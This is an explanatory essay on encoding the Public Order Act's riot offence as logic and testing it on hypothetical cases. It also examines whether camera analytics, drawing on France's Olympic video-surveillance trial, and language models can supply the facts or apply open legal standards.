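Courts already use something similar to this code. The Judiciary's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), a guide for judges, describes written directions and "routes to verdict" like the Stokes list, in which people answer questions in a fixed order, as the norm in criminal trials. *Closing the Loop* suggests that software could check the structure of such reasoning even where the terms are open-textured, for example whether an argument covers every required factor in the right order. A program could use this approach to return a police report that calls an event a riot without considering common purpose, but it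 would still have to accept a report that answers "yes" on common purpose for bad reasons.

### What remains when riot is excluded

When the program rules out riot, people in the group may still have committed violent disorder or affray, depending on which part of the riot test failed. A programmer can turn the code into a test for violent disorder by changing the minimum number of people from twelve to three and deleting `share_common_purpose`. Affray needs only one person, but the violence must be used or threatened towards another person, and words alone can't amount to a threat.

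| Reason for excluding riot | Violent disorder | Affray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than twelve people | Open if at least three | Open |
| Not all present together | Open if at least three were | Open |
| No common purpose | Open | Open |
| No violence used or threatened | Excluded | Excluded |
| All the violence was lawful | Excluded | Excluded |
| Conduct would not frighten a firm person | Excluded | Excluded |

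The program should therefore report which predicate failed. "Riot: false" is accurate both for a choir and for eleven people with petrol bombs.

The offences also overlap. Crimeline's *Gillett* (2023) describes a man who pleaded guilty to riot in Bristol and was sentenced to four years and eight months in prison. He had earlier pleaded guilty to violent disorder, and the court kept that count as an alternative. Even if the facts meet the program's definition of riot, prosecutors may choose a lesser charge, because the CPS tells them to reserve riot for the most serious cases. A judgment published by the National Archives on sentences for the August 2024 disorder includes young men in Teesside and Plymouth who each received 14 months for violent disorder.

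### Eight cases

The table shows what happens when a careful observer at the scene enters the facts. In each case, any predicate not mentioned is either true or does not affect the result.

| Case | Where the code stops | Riot | Violent disorder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three hundred football fans run for the last train | Violence: false | Excluded | Excluded |
| Sixty extras film a battle scene | Unlawful: false | Excluded | Excluded |
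| Six people throw bottles on a march of 2,000 | Twelve or more: false | Excluded | Open |
| Eleven people attack a shop, and a twelfth may have joined in | Twelve or more: undetermined | Undetermined | Open |
| Two hundred people sit down in a main road | Violence: false | Excluded | Excluded |
| Thirty people break down a fence while fleeing tear gas | Unlawful: undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
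| Fifteen marchers fight off people who attack them | Unlawful: false | Excluded | Excluded |
| Ten people attack a police line beside two photographers and three medics | Twelve or more: false | Excluded | Open |

The code excludes riot in six cases and makes no finding in the other two. It never establishes riot, partly because none of the eight cases is an obvious riot. If forty people with bricks and petrol bombs stormed a police station together, all six predicates would probably be true.

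The football fans and the seated protesters are easy cases because nobody uses or threatens violence. The fans may alarm people in their way, but the code doesn't need to check for that. The protesters may still have committed another offence. The CPS's *Protests* lists public nuisance and breach of police conditions among the possibilities.

The battle scene is more awkward because sixty people swinging swords at each other might well meet the Act's broad definition of violence, and riot can take place on private land. The observer excludes riot because the extras agreed to a staged fight and nobody is using unlawful force. But the code has no predicate for acting, so the observer has to realise that the staging is relevant to `all_violence_unlawful`. Someone who treated violence as unlawful unless somebody claimed self-defence would enter "true". If the same person also judged the bystander's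 fear from the finished film, where the crew is out of sight, the code would classify the scene as a riot.

In the case of the six bottle-throwers, the result depends on what the other 1,994 marchers do. If eight of them stand around the throwers waving sticks at the police, fourteen people are using or threatening violence, and the count no longer rules out riot. If the eight only stand there, the result depends on whether presence can be a threat, which is disputed.

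The possible twelfth attacker matters only for riot. Eleven is more than enough for violent disorder, so the program can already find that offence if the other predicates are true. Someone has to establish what the twelfth person did, but not that person's name. Ormerod and Laird cite a violent disorder case in which the court accepted that a person acquitted because of self-defence can't count towards the minimum number. The same reasoning should apply to riot.

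A program can at least identify which missing fact matters. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* tests this on applications for school places in Madrid. For one pupil, the program had no information about a welfare benefit or an English certificate. It found that the pupil would get a place if both were confirmed, but not if the family did not receive the benefit. An official who compares the two results can see that the benefit is worth checking. In the riot case, the same method would show an officer that the evidence about the twelfth attacker is worth checking.

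People fleeing tear gas may break a fence because they have no other way out, or because they want to reach the police on the far side. Whether the damage was unlawful depends partly on their reason. The observer would also need to separate the causes of a bystander's fear, because the Act's test is whether the group's conduct would frighten a firm person, and much of the fear might come from the gas.

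The marchers' example shows why the program has to test each person separately. Suppose nine of the fifteen only defended themselves, four went on hitting a man after he had fallen, and witnesses disagree about the other two. Then c is 4 and m is 2. At most six people count, so riot is still ruled out, but violent disorder is now possible. The observer should also run the code on the people who attacked the march, because they might be rioters even if the marchers were not.

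In the last case, fifteen people are standing together, but the photographers and medics do not count towards the twelve needed for a riot. A program that counted everyone near the violence would include them and find a riot. Even if there were fourteen attackers, and so there might be a real riot, the five photographers and medics would not be guilty just for being there.

### Searching for cases automatically

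Hand-picked cases test only the problems that somebody has thought of. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) describes a more systematic method. Vernie and Grabmair had nine language models turn each of ten provisions of EU law into a tree of conditions, much like the riot code. Software then searched for every combination of true and false values on which two versions of the same provision gave different answers. A language model turned a selection of these combinations into short scenarios that a lawyer could assess.

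Versions that shared most of their structure still disagreed on many cases, so comparing the code line by line would not have been enough. For example, the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that categorises people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators are also divided on this.

The method would work well on the dispute about threats by presence. One version of the riot code could count only people who act violently, and another could also count supporters who stand with them. The software would find that the versions give different results when fewer than twelve people act violently, supporters bring the total to twelve or more, and every other condition is met. A lawyer could then say which version is right, or that the law is unsettled.

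But the search can only recombine conditions that both versions contain. None of the six riot predicates mentions a film crew, so the software would not produce the battle scene. Vernie and Grabmair also acknowledge that they could not verify the step in which a language model pairs conditions from two versions by meaning.

### Adding exceptions

A programmer who hears about the battle scene will probably want to add an exception. The riot rule gets a further condition, `and not exception(G)`, and the programmer starts a list:

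```
exception(G) if filming(G)
exception(G) if fleeing(G)
exception(G) if press_or_medics(G)
```

The list of exceptions deals with three of the eight cases. The programmer would have to add more to cover a snowball fight among forty students or a historical society re-enacting a battle with no cameras. The exceptions also exempt the wrong people. Looters who record themselves count as filming, arsonists who run from the fire count as fleeing, and a man who throws a brick while wearing a press jacket counts as press. The programmer could narrow the first exception to filming "without real violence", but someone would still have to decide what counts as real.

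Dovier and colleagues added exceptions to their program in much the same way. They also used software that learns new rules from past judgments. The software learned from one encoded judgment that anyone who slaps another person has caused "damage", with no further conditions. That rule would also cover an actor who slaps another on stage.

"Unlawful" is difficult to code because nobody can list in advance everything that might make violence lawful. The s(LAW) paper describes a classification of legal problems by Schild and Zeleznikow. It includes a class in which the way the issues combine is known and the answer is yes or no, but only some of the issues are known beforehand. Their example is dangerous driving. Riot seems to belong in the same class, because "unlawful" covers every exception the law recognises, including those that no programmer has thought to list.

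### Adding numbers

The programmer could also replace the terms that require judgement with measurements. The code might treat a group as "present together" if its members are within 20 metres of each other, and treat its conduct as enough to frighten a person of reasonable firmness if its members throw at least ten missiles in a minute.

Both proxies fail in simple cases. Ten paper cups meet the missile threshold, but one petrol bomb does not. If two groups of seven attack the same police line from opposite pavements 25 metres apart, most people would say that all fourteen are in the same place, but the code treats them as separate groups and excludes riot. Raising the distance limit would fix this case, but would also combine unrelated fights in a crowded square.

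No choice of number avoids the problem, because "frightening" has no sharp boundary. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet repeating this eventually leaves a single grain. Similarly, if ten missiles in a minute would frighten a firm person, nine presumably would too.

A third truth value helps a little. *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox* (2026) develops a logic for such cases in which some sentences are neither true nor false, and proves that its truth tables are those of strong Kleene logic. The programmer could likewise write a rule that returns "no" below three missiles, "yes" above thirty and "undetermined" in between. This represents the doubtful cases more accurately, but the programmer must now justify two boundaries, and the rule still returns "no" for the single petrol bomb.

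The number twelve is hardly less arbitrary, as Ormerod and Laird point out. Eleven attackers aren't noticeably less dangerous than twelve. But Parliament enacted twelve, and nobody with legal authority has chosen ten missiles or 20 metres. *Fundamental Limits on Automation of Legal Reasoning* advises people who automate law where the rule is unknown: "Don't just make it up. Have an authority, or don't automate."

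### Adding up points

A points score avoids the all-or-nothing result of joining predicates with "and". Suppose each predicate scores one point if it is true, half a point if it is undetermined and zero if it is false, and five points out of six are enough to classify an event as a riot.

| Case | Predicate that is not true | Points | Result under the score | Result under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
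| Six bottle-throwers with a common purpose | Twelve or more: false | 5 | Riot | Not riot |
| Eleven attackers and a possible twelfth | Twelve or more: undetermined | 5.5 | Riot | No finding |
| Fifteen marchers defending themselves | Unlawful: false | 5 | Riot | Not riot |

The score goes wrong because it lets one element make up for another. The marchers get full marks for numbers, violence and common purpose, which outweigh their having done nothing unlawful. Raising the pass mark to 5.5 would correct the results for the bottle-throwers and the marchers, but would still treat the possible twelfth attacker as certain. Only a pass mark above 5.5 gives the right result in all three cases, because it requires every predicate to be true, as the original rule did by joining them with "and".

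Different weights don't help. If a group can miss one element and still reach the pass mark, some events will be classed as riots that the Act excludes. If the pass mark is high enough that a group fails whenever an element is missing or only partly known, the score gives the same results as a simpler rule that requires every element.

A more defensible plan is to keep "and" between the elements and use points only within `would_frighten_firm_person`. The CPS guidance provides some possible factors. It says that riots may involve a breakdown of law and order, obstruction of the emergency services or large-scale violence, but that none of these is necessary. If each feature earned a fixed number of points, a short, terrifying attack could score too low to meet the test because it did not obstruct an ambulance.

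*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that open-textured terms such as "reasonable" cannot be broken down into well-defined factors. That seems slightly too strong, since lawyers list relevant factors all the time. But they can't fix the weights in advance, because one factor can change the significance of another. A burning torch would greatly increase a bystander's fear if its holder were trying to break into an occupied shop, but would add nothing to it at a memorial vigil. A score with fixed weights would give the torch the same number of points in both cases.

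## Can cameras supply the facts the rule needs?

In the eight riot cases, a careful observer at the scene entered the facts. No police force can post such a person on every corner. Many corners already have a camera, but there are too few people to watch the footage. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, according to *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), a report by the Comité d’évaluation, the official committee that assessed France's trial of video analysis around the 2024 Olympics. Software could analyse far more of the footage, and might also fill in the predicates of a coded rule.

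Cameras can't directly supply most of the facts the rule needs, such as whether people in a crowd share a common purpose. The software relies on proxies instead, for example using a crowd's speed to stand in for panic.

### From pixels to proxies

A video frame records only the colour of each pixel, so software has to work out where the people are. A model trained on many example pictures draws a box around each person it detects. A tracking program then links the boxes from one frame to the next, so it can follow someone for a while without identifying them. Someone also has to calibrate the camera by marking the zone to watch and specifying how distances in the picture correspond to metres on the ground.

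After that, the measurements are mostly arithmetic. The number of boxes in the zone is the count, and the count divided by the area is the density, so 60 people in 12 square metres make five per square metre. If a box moves three metres in two seconds, the person's speed is 1.5 metres per second, and the line between the two positions gives the direction. For posture, another model marks joints such as shoulders and knees, whose positions help to distinguish someone standing from someone lying down. (In very dense crowds the bodies overlap and the boxes fail, so some systems estimate the number of people from the texture of the picture instead.)

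These measurements can be wrong. In the French trial, a person standing safely on a station platform could trigger an alert for being on the track, because their head and chest appeared in front of the rails in the camera's flat image. Even a correct measurement can be a poor proxy for the fact the rule needs.

| Measurement | What someone might use it to show | What else would produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
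| Count | Enough people for a riot | A long bus queue |
| Density | A dangerous crush | The front rows of a concert |
| Speed | Panic | Fans running for a train |
| Direction | A march leaving its permitted route | Marchers whom an officer has sent round a burst water main |
| Posture | A fight | Teammates piling on top of a goalscorer |

### Defined events and unusual ones

One way to turn measurements into alerts is to define the events in advance. For example, someone sets a threshold of five people per square metre, and the software sends an alert whenever the measured density exceeds it. For an event with no simple measure, such as a fire, a model learns from clips that people have labelled as showing a fire or not. In both cases a person has chosen the event, and a lawyer can check whether the choice fits the law.

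Anomaly detection does not need such a list. The software learns what a place usually looks like and flags departures from it. It might therefore catch an event that nobody foresaw, which rule-based systems do badly. But unusual conduct is not necessarily unlawful, or even worrying. Suppose a square has an average of 40 people in it at six in the evening, with a standard deviation of 10, so most evenings there are between 30 and 50. A vigil of 200 people is 16 standard deviations above the average and might well be the strongest alert of the year, while a fight outside a bar that has one every Friday might not register at all.

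This problem especially affects assemblies because people often hold them to be noticed. A police force that treated every anomaly as possible disorder would nearly reverse the UN Human Rights Committee's presumption that an assembly is peaceful.

### France's trial

France chose defined events. A law of May 2023 allowed the trial until 31 March 2025, and only for sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The law banned facial recognition and other biometric methods. It also provided that an alert could not by itself justify a decision about anyone. A decree then listed eight events that the software could look for:

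- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a prohibited or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movement
- excessive density of people
- the start of a fire

None of these is a legal test for disorder, and several are vaguer than they look. The list gives no number for "excessive" density, so the operators had to choose a threshold, often more than ten people at a density above five per square metre.

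Four operators took part. In a single test, the Paris police used up to about 190 cameras, SNCF and the Paris transport company RATP up to 300 each, and the town of Cannes 17. The committee adds these maximums to get about 800 cameras, but the operators used more than that over time. RATP alone used 830 during the Olympics, switching among them every few days. By the end of 2024, the operators had tested the software at 33 events. Two French senators, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), put the total cost at about 0.9 million euros in their *Rapport d’information*.

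The first three operators used software from Wintics, and Cannes used a rival product from Videtics. Neither product kept learning once in use. An alert gave little more than the camera, the time and the type of event, such as "crowd movement" on camera C100 at 12:15. It didn't mark the part of the picture that had triggered it. A program that relied on these alerts for its facts would have to treat "crowd movement" as true without any record of why the software had reported it.

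### The results by type of event

The table gives the operators' own figures, as the committee reports them. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, meaning only that the software detected what the operator had set it to detect.

| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | Correct | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Density | SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 359 | 90% |
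| Density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| Prohibited area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| Prohibited area | SNCF, all operational use | 893 | 660 | 74% |
| Wrong way | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 102 | 38% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 2 | 100% |
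| Crowd movement | SNCF and RATP, Olympics | 0 | 0 | None to calculate |

SNCF's 100% for density is much weaker evidence than RATP's 88% because it rests on only five alerts. A system with a true precision of 55% would still get all five right about one time in twenty.

The results for abandoned objects were poor for understandable reasons. Of SNCF's 168 false positives, 94 were station furniture and 35 were puddles, reflections, patches of light and the like. The software also sometimes classified people sitting still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. This is a more serious mistake than mistaking a bench for a bag, but both count equally in the overall precision figure.

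Crowd movement is the event closest to disorder, and the evidence on it is the thinnest. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no alert during the Olympics, though it had received one earlier at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF reported that groups walking in the same direction at an ordinary pace could trigger a false alert, and that a rapid gathering or dispersal was hard to define. The committee lists crowd movement among the events with broadly satisfactory results but two pages later calls the results uncertain, which fits the figures better.

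The software performed worst at detecting fires and falls. It flagged headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset as fires, and in Cannes it once flagged the pavement as a person lying on the ground. The Paris police gave up on detecting falls before operational use began.

The Cannes trial also shows how much the usefulness of alerts depends on the settings. During the 2024 film festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, about two a minute. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. Later in the year the town chose better-placed cameras, raised the alert thresholds and worked more closely with Videtics, and its officers found the alerts much more manageable. At the Christmas market the software detected the weapons of soldiers on patrol, which it had missed in the spring. It also detected toy pistols and a blunt katana won at a fairground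 stall, and the katana led to the only visit by officers in the Cannes trial.

(One of the committee's totals is hard to reconcile with the rest. It puts correct alerts at over 80% of SNCF's 989 during the Olympics, which would require at least 685 correct alerts for prohibited areas. But it counts only 660 of these for all SNCF's operational use, which seems to include the Games.)

### Two kinds of false positive

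The committee calls an alert an operational false positive when the software did what its settings required but the alert was of no use to the operator, as when a railway worker with permission to be on the tracks sets off a prohibited-area alert. A technical false positive is an error by the software itself, as when it mistook insects and moving branches for intruders at Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site outside Paris.

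Some alerts are hard to classify. The software may flag a suitcase that stands alone for a minute when its owner is just outside the picture. The committee accepts that this could count as a correct detection, since an operator might reasonably want to check. Each operator drew up its own criteria for such cases, so their precision figures aren't strictly comparable.

Far fewer alerts were operationally relevant than technically correct. Of SNCF's 270 alerts for abandoned objects, 102 (38%) were technically correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning and maintenance equipment, leaving only 21 (8%) that were relevant. The drop was even larger at RATP, which received 2,085 alerts during the Olympics, of which 1,569 were technically correct and 14 were operationally relevant. This was partly because the stations had so many staff during the Games that someone was often already dealing with the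 problem.

Neither measure establishes whether a legal test has been met. Suppose a density alert correctly reports that a vigil has packed a narrow street, and this helps the officer in charge decide to open a side road to relieve the pressure. If the system had labelled the same measurement "disorder", the label would have been a false positive, because nobody at the vigil had done anything that met a legal test for disorder.

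### Events nobody counted

Precision also doesn't measure how many events a system misses. To count those, people have to watch the footage and compare what they find with the alerts. The operators rarely did this, mostly because they lacked time and staff.

SNCF later checked its control room's incident records and found no event that the software should have detected with the cameras and settings in use. It also looked into crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 and concluded that none of the cameras set to measure density had a view that would have let them detect it. A record of alerts from that day would therefore have shown no excessive density at the station, just as Anna's unasked question became a "no" in the earlier example.

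The Paris police made no such checks of their own. When the committee visited Vaires-sur-Marne, the software had detected two police patrols entering a closed area, but nobody had checked whether it had missed any others. The police looked into it at the committee's request and found there had been only two. The committee would also have liked staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag or entering a closed area, to see whether the software raised an alert.

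Without such tests, it is impossible to tell whether RATP had no crowd-movement alerts because no dangerous surge took place or because one did and stayed below the threshold. An operator can nearly always improve precision by raising the threshold, and if nobody counts missed events, the improvement appears to have no downside.

### The law after the Games

Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it, and favoured a longer trial, which Parliament had some difficulty arranging. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Contribution exterieure LQDN 2025 885 DC* (2025), a submission by a digital rights group that opposes the technology, the Constitutional Council ruled in April 2025 that an extension was unrelated to the transport security bill to which legislators had added it. Parliament later extended the trial to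 the end of 2027, and the government then sought three more years. Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reports that de La Gontrie told the Senate that the technology "doesn't work" for crowd movement. Her own report had more accurately called the results uncertain. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the system indispensable and said that it only assisted people who had too many screens to watch.

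The RIPOST law of 18 August 2026 extends the trial until the end of 2030. Operators may now use the software not only at events and on the transport serving them, but also in and around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) objects that authorisations for these places can last three months and that officials can renew them for as long as the threat persists, which could make the surveillance almost permanent. In early October the interior minister had not yet published the list of places.

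Political marches remain outside the trial because they aren't sporting, recreational or cultural events. Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026) found no report of the software's use at that month's protests over the cost of living, although the police flew drones over some of them. The trial might still cover a march that passed a listed building. Some Paris police officers told the committee that the technology could help keep public order, for example when a march suddenly changes direction.

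### Counting a protest in Manchester

British police have already used video analysis at a protest. On 9 March 2025, before Manchester United played Arsenal at Old Trafford, Greater Manchester Police flew a drone over the stadium and surrounding streets. Software from the company N-AI mapped each person in the footage as a dot and sent crowd figures to the commanders almost at once. Kirchmaier (2025), in *Using AI to improve public safety at public events*, describes how this helped them follow a pre-match protest as it merged with the arriving crowd. The analysis covered more than two and a half hours of footage and also helped the commanders find obstructions, some of which were police vans.

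Kirchmaier led the research group that ran the trial, and his account is enthusiastic. He claims "100 per cent system reliability" without defining reliability, which may mean no more than that the software never crashed. He gives no error rate and no comparison with a careful count by hand. He also describes real-time density figures, but the senior officer he quotes expected the system to measure density "soon". The same officer thought the software's counts were far more accurate than those of the specialist officers who used to make them. The officer may be right, since software is well suited to counting from overhead.

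Even a perfect count of the crowd wouldn't be enough to apply the riot code. A commander who sees 600 dots on the map knows roughly how many officers to send. But the code depends on how many people are using or threatening unlawful violence for a common purpose, and the dots don't show that.

### Detecting violence on unfamiliar footage

Software that detects violence would come closer to supplying the facts the legal standard requires. Violence wasn't among the eight events in the French trial, although RATP staff asked for a way to detect fights and SNCF staff for a way to detect violent acts. The trial therefore gives no direct evidence on how well software detects violence in a crowd.

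It does give reason to distrust a test on familiar footage. Before France awarded the contracts, a national laboratory tested five competing systems on videos the interior ministry had prepared for the test. The committee found that results in real places differed from those in the laboratory. Camera height and distance, rain, darkness and crowd size all affected the results. Operators had calibrated many cameras in fine weather before the Olympics, and had to switch some off when the Games opened in heavy rain. At Cannes, the weapon detector responded to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses.

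A violence detector would have the same weakness, probably in a worse form. It learns from clips that people have labelled "violent" or "not violent", and it can use any feature that separates the two sets. If most of the violent clips show jerky movement at night and most of the others show people walking in daylight, the model may learn to detect jerky movement at night. It could then do very well on other clips from the same collection but badly at an evening carnival. A useful test would need footage from other cameras, places and kinds of event, including lively crowds in which nobody is fighting. The labels need checking too, because the labellers had to decide whether a shove was violence, and the UN Committee and the Public Order Act treat minor force differently.

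### Why most alerts can be wrong

A detector can perform well on a balanced set of test clips and still send mostly false alerts, because disorder is rare. Suppose a system monitors 10,000 gatherings in a year, and 100 of them meet the legal test for violent disorder. The system detects 90% of those and wrongly sends an alert for 5% of the other 9,900. It produces 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alerts are correct. An officer who has heard that the system "detects 90% of disorder" might wrongly assume that an alert is probably correct.

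In general, if p is the share of gatherings that are disorderly, r the share of those that the system detects, and f the share of the other gatherings that set off an alert, then:

```
precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))
```

The table changes one figure at a time.

| Invented case | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| The system detects all the disorder | 100 | 495 | 17% |
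| False alarms fall from 5% to 0.5% | 90 | about 50 | 65% |
| Only 10 gatherings are disorderly | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1,000 gatherings are disorderly | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Detecting more of the true cases hardly helps, because the false alerts come from the 9,900 gatherings where there was nothing to detect. For nine alerts in ten to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The last two rows also show that a precision figure from one setting doesn't apply to another. The same system would look respectable at high-risk football matches but nearly useless at vigils.

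The absence of an alert is more informative. In the first case, the system raises no alert at 9,415 gatherings, and only ten of those are disorderly. This would somewhat reassure a commander deciding where to send officers, but it wouldn't help people caught up in the disorder at those ten.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate may be optimistic for a system that runs continuously. Suppose one camera has a 1% chance of a false alert in any hour. Over a five-hour march, the chance of at least one false alert is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With 20 cameras it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, if their errors are independent. As with the speed sensor that could produce 124 tickets from one drive, the result depends on how often the system makes a decision. The French trial can't provide a realistic false-alarm rate, because calculating one also requires a count of the times when nothing happened and the system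 sent no alert.

### What sharper pictures leave open

The software in the French trial is already dated. The committee expected newer systems, which combine language and image models, to perform very well. Suppose such a system gets every position, movement and blow right, in any weather. It would help greatly with the parts of the riot code that can be counted or observed. It could show that three people threw bottles and that the photographers beside them threw nothing, which might save the photographers from arrest.

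The crowd's purpose would still have to be inferred. If a crowd splits in two and moves round both sides of a police line, the marchers may be trying to surround the officers or to reach the metro station behind them. Their chants or messages might settle it, but silent images from a street camera contain neither. Likewise, when marchers suddenly change direction, which the Paris officers wanted to detect, they could be breaching police conditions or obeying an officer who has just closed the road.

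Lawfulness often depends on facts that a camera cannot capture. During the Cannes festival, everyone the software detected in prohibited areas was a security guard at the venue. The detections were correct, but the guards were allowed to be there. A list of authorised staff would solve this problem because permission to enter is known in advance, but nobody can know in advance who will have to defend themselves at a march.

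Footage can help a court decide whether someone's force was reasonable, for instance by showing how close an attacker was and whether there was room to retreat. But, as in Ben Stokes's trial, the court judges the force against the danger as the defendant saw it, which may differ from what the camera recorded. Two jurors could watch a flawless recording of a man punching someone who had raised a bottle, agree on every movement, and still disagree about whether he should have stopped after the first punch.

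## Can a language model apply the standard instead?

A coded definition of "reasonable" would hide a disagreement like the one between the two jurors without settling it. Some lawyers and researchers therefore propose leaving the word undefined. They would give a language model the legal text and a description of the facts, and ask it whether the force was reasonable or the disruption serious.

The request might contain section 12 of the Public Order Act, a page about the march that closed a hospital road for forty minutes, and the question of whether the disruption was "prolonged". The model builds its reply piece by piece, using probabilities it learned in training. The reply can include reasons as well as a conclusion.

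A rule-based system would compare forty minutes with the programmer's threshold. It couldn't use a fact it had no field for, such as the hospital having moved its emergency department that week. A language model can use that fact if the description mentions it. But no one can look up a language model's threshold the way they could read a 30-minute limit in the rule-based system's code. The practical way to find the model's boundary is to ask it about many cases, and it may answer the same question differently on another day.

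In Kaplow's terms, this looks like a standard, because the answer comes after the event. But training had fixed much of what the model would treat as "prolonged" before the march took place, although nobody had written it down.

### Precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal based on a real prosecution at the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

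Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had shown the same pattern in the original research, while the federal judges responded more to sympathy than to precedent. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning it decided by the legal materials alone.

They then tried to make it decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it outright to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary for lawyers, take this as a sign that the formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. That is too strong, since a few failed prompts can't distinguish the architecture from the training. (Claude, a rival model, wrote the summary, and the two authors edited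 it lightly.)

The summary also suggests that GPT-4o lacks the wisdom that leads experienced judges to depart from precedent. That criticism holds only if the departures are wise. If a judge lets off a likeable defendant and convicts an unlikeable one on the same evidence, many people would call that bias. An officer who finds a march less disruptive because he supports its cause makes the same mistake, and a formalist model might avoid it.

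The human result is also less certain than the contrast makes it seem. If the researchers divided the 31 judges evenly among the four versions, each version had only about eight judges.

### A rule and a standard for the same accident

A second experiment compares rules and standards directly. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern a fictitious car accident. They varied whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and in which of those states both parties lived. They also varied which side was more sympathetic and whether the judge was sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota.

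The last difference was whether the law was a rule or a standard. Wyoming's rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Under South Dakota's standard, the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which can depend on several connections, including where the parties live.

Each judge had 50 minutes. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the rule constrained the judges more than the standard did. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges, which makes it harder to generalise from the war crimes case. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) adds that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide by the older rule about the place of the accident.

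Posner and Saran later gave the accident case to language models. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, says the models applied the law consistently and without mistake, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, released in 2025, followed the law every time under both the rule and the standard.

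The perfect score under a standard gives little reason to expect the same accuracy in deciding whether forty minutes is "prolonged". To score the answers, the researchers needed a correct one, and nobody has a similar correct answer for "prolonged". They also counted any departure from the correct answer as an error, but a judge who departs from the obvious answer under a standard may be using the latitude that the standard allows. The accident case also asks a technical question about a small number of connections to two states.

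In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied questions with no demonstrably correct answer. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, models from 2024 and 2025, with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The six experiments used short invented cases and produced about 50,000 decisions.

People tended to balance the legal rule against the justice of the case, while the models mostly applied whichever one they were instructed to follow and disregarded the other. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Unlike in *Judge AI*, prompts about sympathy and requests to predict a judge's decision made the models somewhat less formalistic, though they stayed far more rigid than people.

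The wording of the model's instructions therefore matters a good deal. Suppose the police order a march to end by four o'clock, and it overruns by ten minutes while medics treat a marcher who has collapsed. A police force that told a model to apply the law might get a finding of breach, while one that told it to be fair might get the opposite. The study is weaker evidence about terms such as "reasonable", because there the law itself tells the decision-maker to consider the circumstances, and a formalist can follow that instruction.

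### Five models and 56 rules

The accident judges disagreed with each other when applying the same legal text, and models may do the same. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models disagree. Five freely available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules. The rules came from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic published in 2023 to guide its Claude models.

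For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One of the two was a very open standard that required a reply to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

These figures count a case as a disagreement even when only one model differs from the rest, which makes disagreement look more widespread than it is. If each of five models independently departed from the usual answer one time in ten, they would fail to agree in 41% of cases. But to produce the 85% disagreement on the worst rules, each model would have to depart from the usual answer about one time in three, so the models did interpret those rules differently.

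He and colleagues also used a finer measure, the entropy of the answers. If p is the share of interpreters who find that a reply complies, then:

```
disagreement = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)
```

The result is 0 when all the models give the same answer and 1 when they split evenly. With five models, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

To reduce the disagreement, He and colleagues borrowed two devices from American law. One was the canons of interpretation, general guidelines that courts use to read legal texts. The researchers turned twelve of these into prompts. One prompt instructed the model to read a rule narrowly, by its text, and another to read it broadly, by its purpose. The other ten came from more specific canons, such as the one against adding to a text what its drafters left out.

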